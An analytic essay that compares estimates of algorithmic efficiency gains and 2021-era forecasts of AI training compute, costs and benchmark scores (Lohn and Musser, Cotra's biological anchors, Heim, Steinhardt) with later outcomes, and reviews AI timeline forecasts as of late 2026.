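More recent studies use tests of knowledge and reasoning instead of text prediction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and tracks how much compute a model needs to reach a given level. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compare 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They find that methods shared across the field became 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024.

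| Estimate | Task | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 times (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks | 6 times (2 to 50) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | about 3.4 times |

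Other estimates are higher still. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governing advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and guessed about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. His guess includes training after the main stage, which the 2024 study left out.

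Ho also accepts a serious criticism of the 2024 method, which assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. If those with more compute also had better techniques, the analysis could confuse the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. The assumption is wrong, at least for recent models. In Mertens and colleagues' data, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, and even two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold.

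They attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute, which grew roughly 5,000-fold at the frontier of their data. But their best model from the first period is Llama 2 70B, so that period's data must not include GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Record training compute rose only 22-fold between GPT-4 and Grok-3, which came out in February 2025. Compared with that, a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods is substantial.

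### Do the gains depend on scale?

Effective compute assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from a modern language model one at a time. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold gain, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the transformer.

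The transformer itself was different. Its advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold in their smallest runs to 29-fold in larger ones. Extending the two curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they reconstructed the total gain since 2012:

352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's split) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Measured in doublings, 88% of the progress came from the first two changes, both of which help large runs more than small ones. An academic group with a small budget would have seen perhaps a 20-fold gain over the same decade. If most of the gain appears only as compute grows, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

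The total depends on a long extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and they extended the results to 1.3×10^22 FLOP. A small change in the slope of either curve would greatly alter the figure of 352. The first version of their paper gave a total of 6,930, about twice the revised total, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the older number. Both versions put the part that does not depend on scale at about 2.6-fold.

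*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large training runs, but suggests this may be because researchers expected compute to keep growing and so looked for methods that work well at scale. If compute stopped growing, they might find more methods that work well in smaller runs.

Better data may also explain the fast measured rates. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers had gained more from cleaner and better-chosen text than from new algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models on every combination of seven public training recipes and seven public text collections dating from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text was worth 12 times the compute and the newest recipe 3.7 times. Together they were worth about 15 times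 the compute, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44 times expected if the two gains multiplied.

That result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little room for useless text, and that many inventions mattered because they kept huge runs stable, which a small experiment cannot measure. Still, their results and those of Gundlach and colleagues are good reasons not to apply a single yearly rate to runs of every size.

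### The argument from diminishing returns

While developers were planning larger models, some researchers argued that the approach was becoming unaffordable. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, traced the problem to networks with more parameters than examples. NoisyStudent, then the best image classifier, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million images. Their argument runs as follows:

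1. Making a statistical model k times as accurate takes about k² times as many examples.
2. If the network must stay larger than its dataset, its parameters also grow by k².
3. Compute depends on parameters multiplied by examples, so it grows by k⁴.

Halving the error should therefore take at least 16 times the compute. In practice, the compute used by image classifiers grew as roughly the ninth power of the improvement. According to *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, the same researchers' 2021 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, this means that halving the error takes more than 500 times the compute (2^9 = 512).

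Halving the error on Kaplan and colleagues' curve takes a million times the compute. That is even more than the previous figure, but the two do not measure the same thing, because part of the error in predicting text can never be eliminated.

CSET found a similar pattern in programming. Raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. If that trend continued, a $1 billion model would reach 80% and a $1 trillion model would reach 90%.

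*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) finds that, across the whole field, computing power doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled only every ten. In the paper's economic model, doubling computing power raises research output by 15% unless the number of researchers also grows. But papers and patents are a poor measure of what models can do, and the paper's index of benchmark results doubled faster, every two and a half to three years.

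One reply is that researchers find ways to get the same results with less compute. CSET notes that the best programming results had already exceeded the trend because people used existing models more cleverly. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu's rate would reduce the compute needed for a given result 512-fold in under seven years, without any larger training runs. Thompson and colleagues' *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* also concludes that rising costs will force the field towards more efficient methods.

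Small gains in accuracy can also be worth a lot. A model that gets each step of a 100-step task right 98% of the time will finish 13% of such tasks without a mistake. At 99%, it will finish 37%. Because halving the error rate per step nearly triples the number of tasks completed, a customer may pay far more for the improvement than one percentage point of accuracy seems to be worth.

Thompson and colleagues were right about the shape of the curve, which later scaling laws share. The curve doesn't show when to stop adding compute, because that depends on what the next improvement is worth and how much developers can spend.

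### Later training and compute at answer time

In 2021, language models were trained mostly by predicting text, and they began answering immediately. Developers have since added long stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is adjusted to strengthen whatever led to success. They also let models work through a problem at length before answering. Scaling laws for text prediction don't cover either of these changes.

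A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 100-billion-parameter model uses about 10^14 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 10^16 FLOP. The answer may then be much better, although the training compute is the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats compute at answer time as a separate way to improve a model that is already trained.

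Ho cites an estimate that reasoning raised the first reasoning models' scores on science and mathematics tests as much as ten times the training compute would have. These models also cost more to run, so part of the gain comes from shifting spending from training to use. Even without the extra reasoning, other changes since 2020 have improved models a great deal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU.

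Comparing models by training compute now requires knowing whether the figure includes reinforcement learning and how long each model may work on an answer. Developers rarely publish either, so there is no reliable public estimate of how fast these later stages are becoming more efficient. The compute used for reinforcement learning could at first grow much faster than total compute because it started as a small share of the total. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warns that progress may slow once reinforcement learning has caught up with the available compute, since its compute can then grow only as fast as the chip supply.

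## How the forecasts of the time compare with what happened

Around 2021, people who studied AI compute forecast dates, costs and scores that can be checked against later data. Some expected growth in compute to stall within a few years. Others used that growth to predict when AI would transform the world.

### The forecast of a slowdown

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser forecast that training compute could not keep growing at the pace of the previous decade, because training was becoming too expensive, there were too few AI chips, and very large models caused "traffic jams" between the processors they were split across. They still expected compute to grow, but thought future progress would depend more on better algorithms and hardware.

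Their method was to extend OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time until it gave an impossible result. The trend line stood at about 20,000 petaFLOP/s-days when GPT-3 came out in May 2020, and the rest is arithmetic:

1. The end of 2021 was 19 months later, or 5.6 doublings: 20,000 × 2^5.6 ≈ 970,000. Lohn and Musser give just over a million petaFLOP/s-days.
2. At $450 per petaFLOP/s-day, such a run would cost over $450 million.
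3. With 3% growth a year, US GDP would be about $26 trillion in 2026. That is 58,000 times as much, or 15.8 doublings.
4. 15.8 × 3.4 months ≈ 54 months, which leads to June 2026.

Under the forecast, a single training run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and would later have cost more than GDP. Cheaper computing would have delayed the point at which it overtook GDP by only five months if the computation a dollar buys doubled every four years, or eleven months if it doubled every two years.

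The forecast limit on chips came even sooner, in December 2025, when one model would have needed every accelerator in every data centre for three years. The forecast overestimated the chip supply, but this hardly affects the date, because an error moves it only by the doubling time multiplied by log2 of the error. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, a tenfold error moves the date by 3.4 × 3.3, or about 11 months.

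The date when a training run would cost as much as US GDP depends heavily on the growth rate. The amortised cost of frontier runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Megatron-Turing NLG's $4 million, a run would not cost as much as US GDP until about 2040.

### What slowed and what kept growing

Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling trend could not last, and it had already broken. Megatron-Turing, the largest well-documented dense model of 2021, took about 9,950 petaFLOP/s-days, a hundredth of what the trend implied for the end of that year. They suspected this, but they also wrote that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. By their own figures, GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied, which put it eight months behind.

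But training runs kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, from July 2025, took nearly six million petaFLOP/s-days, about 580 times Megatron-Turing's total. The first known run above a million was Grok-3, in February 2025, three years later than the old trend implied. If that trend had continued, the largest run of July 2025 would have needed about five billion petaFLOP/s-days.

None of the three obstacles stopped this growth. Developers found the money, and chip supply was far from limiting training in 2021, when the largest run used about 0.3% of the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips. On traffic jams, Lohn and Musser cited experts who doubted that anyone could divide a transformer among many more processors, but the number of chips in a frontier run has grown about 1.7-fold a year since 2018.

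The mistake affected their advice to policymakers, which was to concentrate on attracting and training researchers rather than outspending rivals on computing power. Skilled researchers did matter, but a country that neglected compute as a result would have missed most of a 580-fold increase.

### The GPT-4 they imagined

Lohn and Musser also estimated what it would take to train GPT-4, which did not yet exist. They defined it as a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 and used Kaplan and colleagues' equations to find the minimum compute.

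| | Imagined GPT-4 | Estimates for the real GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17.5 trillion | Undisclosed |
| Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) | At least 450,000 | About 243,000 |
| Cost at $450 per petaFLOP/s-day | About $200 million | About $109 million |
| Amortised cost | Not estimated | $40 million |

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that training GPT-4 cost $100 million. That figure may include the cost of earlier experiments.

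The compute estimate was within a factor of two, but the imagined model would have used that compute poorly. At six operations per parameter per token, 450,000 petaFLOP/s-days would train a model with 17.5 trillion parameters on only 370 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would be better used to train a model with about 570 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. A forecaster who expected capability to follow parameter count would have greatly overestimated how large a model needed to be.

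The report suggested that GPT-4 had been "slow to arrive" because OpenAI was turning GPT-3 into products such as the programming tool Codex. GPT-4 came out 14 months after the report. The 100-trillion-parameter model in the report's chip calculation would have cost over $2 billion and used about 4.9 million petaFLOP/s-days of computing power. Grok 4 used more computing power than that three and a half years after the report.

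### Biological anchors

Lohn and Musser asked when growth in training compute would have to stop. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had examined whether that growth could make a "transformative" model possible before it stopped. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when a developer could afford to train such a model, whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

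Nobody knew how much compute such a model needed, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. According to Epoch AI's summary, she weighed six answers, called anchors, each expressed as the compute needed with 2020 algorithms:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
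| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes minutes to days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

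The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low. The "horizon" is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate when a model predicts the next word, but may take months when it runs a research project.

Cotra then forecast how much compute developers could afford. Here is a simplified version for the medium-horizon anchor, using her central assumptions:

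1. A dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. Doubling every 2.5 years gives 4×10^17 in 2025.
2. The largest run of 2025 costs $1 billion, which buys 4×10^26 FLOP.
3. Algorithms also become twice as efficient every 2.5 years, so this is worth 1.6×10^27 FLOP with 2020 methods.
4. After 2025, spending doubles every two years. With cheaper computation and better algorithms, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year.
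5. The anchor is 19 million times higher, which takes about 19 years and leads to 2044.

The full model combined all the anchors and capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. It gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

### How her assumptions turned out

Cotra's $1 billion run in step 2 would have used 4×10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5×10^26. That is close for a forecast made five years ahead, though two errors partly cancelled out. Grok 4's amortised cost was $500 million, half of what Cotra had assumed, but each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much computation as she had expected. She based her prices on chip rental, and rental estimates are typically about twice the amortised cost, so her spending forecast may have been closer than this comparison suggests.

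Cotra's forecasts for the years before 2025 were less accurate. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives them as $20 million for the largest training run by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing had amortised costs of $2 million and $4 million. Cotra argued that unreleased models might cost two to eight times as much as public ones, but even eight times Megatron-Turing's cost is well short of $80 million. Spending later grew faster than she expected.

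A forecasting tournament in 2022 provides a comparison. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, set Cotra's assumptions beside those of about 30 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests:

| Assumption | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $500 million in 2025 |
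| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | About 2.2 years at 32-bit precision |
| Time for the compute needed for a given result to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 8.4 months for language models |

The superforecasters' figure for algorithms comes from a question that covered only image recognition. Putting their answers into Cotra's model moves its median date from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because they expected spending to grow slowly. Their more cautious spending forecast was much less accurate than Cotra's. GPT-4, which OpenAI released five months after the tournament, had already cost more to train than they forecast for 2024.

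Cotra's largest error was in estimating how fast algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, reports that her forecast and a later version of the model put growth in effective compute at about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the gap comes from the assumption that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by 200%. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part. She started from Hernandez and Brown's rate for image classifiers, then lowered it because she expected progress on broad abilities to be slower than on a single test.

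Algorithmic progress has a large effect on the date. With algorithms improving threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's compute is worth about 1.2×10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. The medium-horizon anchor is 250,000 times larger, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close that gap by late 2030. Astral Codex Ten cites a recalculation by John Crox that also gives 2030.

The corrected model may still be wrong. The anchors matter more than anything else in the calculation, and nobody can check them until someone trains a transformative model. One commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* got a median of about 2030 from the original model just by using a different distribution for the compute needed. Algorithmic progress is also hard to measure, and if it has been much slower than 3-fold a year, Cotra's original assumption was better than it now looks.

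Critics at the time disagreed about where the model was weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten counters that scaling has stayed fairly predictable, even after reasoning models arrived in 2024. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the result depended almost entirely on Moore's law continuing. Moore's law was the wrong input, but he was right that one or two rough guesses could decide the result. Marius Hobbhahn, of the research group Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for price trends and algorithmic progress. Ranges would have given early dates a higher probability.

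### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in her earlier forecast) and 60% by 2050.

Cotra shortened her forecast mainly because she lowered the bar for transformative AI. She had pictured an AI that could do nearly all the work of a remote scientist, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then help automate everything else. Programming gives quick feedback, so this change also made the short-horizon anchors, which need less computation, more plausible. She also corrected her starting price for computation, since better chips, bulk discounts and higher utilisation meant that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much as she had assumed (2.5 × 2.5 ×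 1.5).

Cotra counted one change, however, as a reason for longer timelines: the Chinchilla result, even though it had shown how to get a better model from the same compute. Her model sets the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, and under the Chinchilla rule a network of that size needs more data. A reader objected in the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that a more efficient way to improve models should bring the date closer. The objection is sound if the target is a level of performance, and fails only if a transformative model must be as large as a brain.

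Cotra now works at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. One of its measures is a model's time horizon, which is how long a software task can take a person before the model's success rate falls to half. In January 2026 the longest time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

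She has also erred in the other direction. When she scored her predictions for 2025 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

### Heim's series on compute

Lennart Heim's 2021 series, *Transformative AI and Compute*, used Cotra's anchors as milestones but was more careful about trends. Heim noted that only three systems, AlphaStar, Meena and GPT-3, had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. He warned against assuming that the 3.4-month doubling trend would return, but did not predict that the largest runs would stop growing.

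Extending each of the period's doubling times from GPT-3 to July 2025 shows how much the choice mattered:

| Doubling time | Source | Compute expected in July 2025 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2018 | 8.5×10^28 | 170 times too high |
| 6.2 months | Heim, 2021 | 3.0×10^26 | 1.7 times too low |
| 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues, 2022, large-scale models | 2.3×10^25 | 22 times too low |

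Heim's rate came closest to what happened, but partly by luck, because it described all the notable systems in an incomplete dataset, many of them small, rather than the largest runs. The 9.9-month rate did describe the largest models, but it came from a period that included the pause after GPT-3.

### The benchmark forecasts of 2021

Particular skills are hard to predict from compute forecasts, and people who forecast those skills directly also had trouble. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by mid-2022. Two of the benchmarks, MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems) and MMLU, tested language models.

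| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasters began, and they expected it to nearly double. They also expected it to pass 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time, but it passed 50% in one year. Results on the other two benchmarks, which tested video recognition and resistance to deliberately misleading images, were much closer to the forecasts.

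The MMLU forecasters could not have known about Gopher, which DeepMind had trained but not yet published. Gopher scored 60.0%, above their forecast, and Chinchilla then set the actual record.

The MATH result came from Minerva, which Google made by training its PaLM model further on mathematical and scientific text. Minerva wrote out its working, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts. PaLM had used only about three times as much compute as Megatron-Turing, so a forecaster who predicted the compute correctly would still have needed to foresee the other changes. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update described both records as simple, mostly familiar techniques combined with massive compute. The forecasters had extended a slow trend in scores without allowing for several known improvements being combined.

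### Will compute growth slow now?

The current argument for a slowdown is similar to Lohn and Musser's but uses better numbers. Once training runs stop getting longer, perhaps around 2027, growth in compute would come only from more and faster chips. At past rates, those would double compute every nine or ten months, instead of every five or six.

Money and power are later limits on the size of training runs. If amortised costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, a run will cost $10 billion around the end of 2028 and $100 billion in 2031. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a $10 billion run seems affordable, but a $100 billion run would take a much larger company or a government. If the power needed for a frontier run keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, it will reach about 9 gigawatts by the end of 2030, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors.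 The shortage of high-bandwidth memory may limit training runs before money or power does.

As in 2022, the date when compute reaches each limit depends less on the limit's size than on the growth rate. When compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold error in a limit moves that date by only 17 months. So it is fairly safe to predict slower growth by the early 2030s, but we can't infer from this whether the slowdown has begun.

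CNAS projected in 2024 that frontier runs could reach about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1×10^28 FLOP, by the late 2020s or early 2030s before cost and hardware limited further growth. The largest outside estimate for a run so far, for Anthropic's Mythos 5, is about a sixteenth of that. At the seven-month doubling time CNAS used, the remaining four doublings would take a little over two years. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* also expected compute growth to start slowing around 2029. It treated GPT-5's apparent lack of a much better base model as some evidence that OpenAI saw weaker returns from pretraining than from reinforcement learning.

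The latest records, estimated at only 2 to 2.6 times Grok 4's compute, look like an early slowdown. Megatron-Turing also looked like one in 2021, but the next two records each came at a rate of one doubling in less than four months. The two cases differ because developers in 2021 could expand by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, while OpenAI alone already used 10 to 15% of them at the end of 2025.

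### Timelines in November 2026

Slower growth in compute would matter less if AI systems were improving the algorithms. The newest forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, rest on that possibility. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it sooner than anyone else in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

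Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They turn this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which matches 2^0.8. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation puts AI's part of that at 1.2 to 2.4. A 1.2-fold speed-up would be a modest gain, while a 2.4-fold one would put progress well ahead of the scenario.

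Like Cotra's model, the group's model projects effective compute and estimates when it will reach the amount needed for a particular level of AI, in this case an "automated coder", an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. It originally set that amount using METR's time horizons rather than by comparing models with brains. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They therefore added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

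The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. *AI 2027* described machines taking over AI research in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* put Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation at 2029 and Eli Lifland's in the early 2030s. Then Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the required horizon from three years to one. Lowering the required horizon alone moves the date about six months earlier (log2(3) × 4), and the shorter doubling time moves it 15 months earlier over ten doublings.

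Changes this large within a year are a reason to treat 2027 as imprecise, but not evidence that it is too early. Superforecasters who relied on slow trends in 2022 did badly, and Cotra has mostly needed to move her capability forecasts to earlier dates.

The main disagreement is over whether AI research is limited by researchers' labour or by compute for experiments. If labour is the limit, AI that does researchers' work should speed up progress, and better AI should speed it up further, but if compute is the limit, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. A commenter argued for the compute limit in response to Cotra's update in 2022, noting that even small experiments often run short of compute and that the records on MATH and MMLU had needed huge runs. METR's estimate suggests that AI can speed up research considerably despite this limit, at least for now. Davidson (2026), in *Updates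 from METR report*, considers the estimate strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come faster even when the supply of compute stays fixed.
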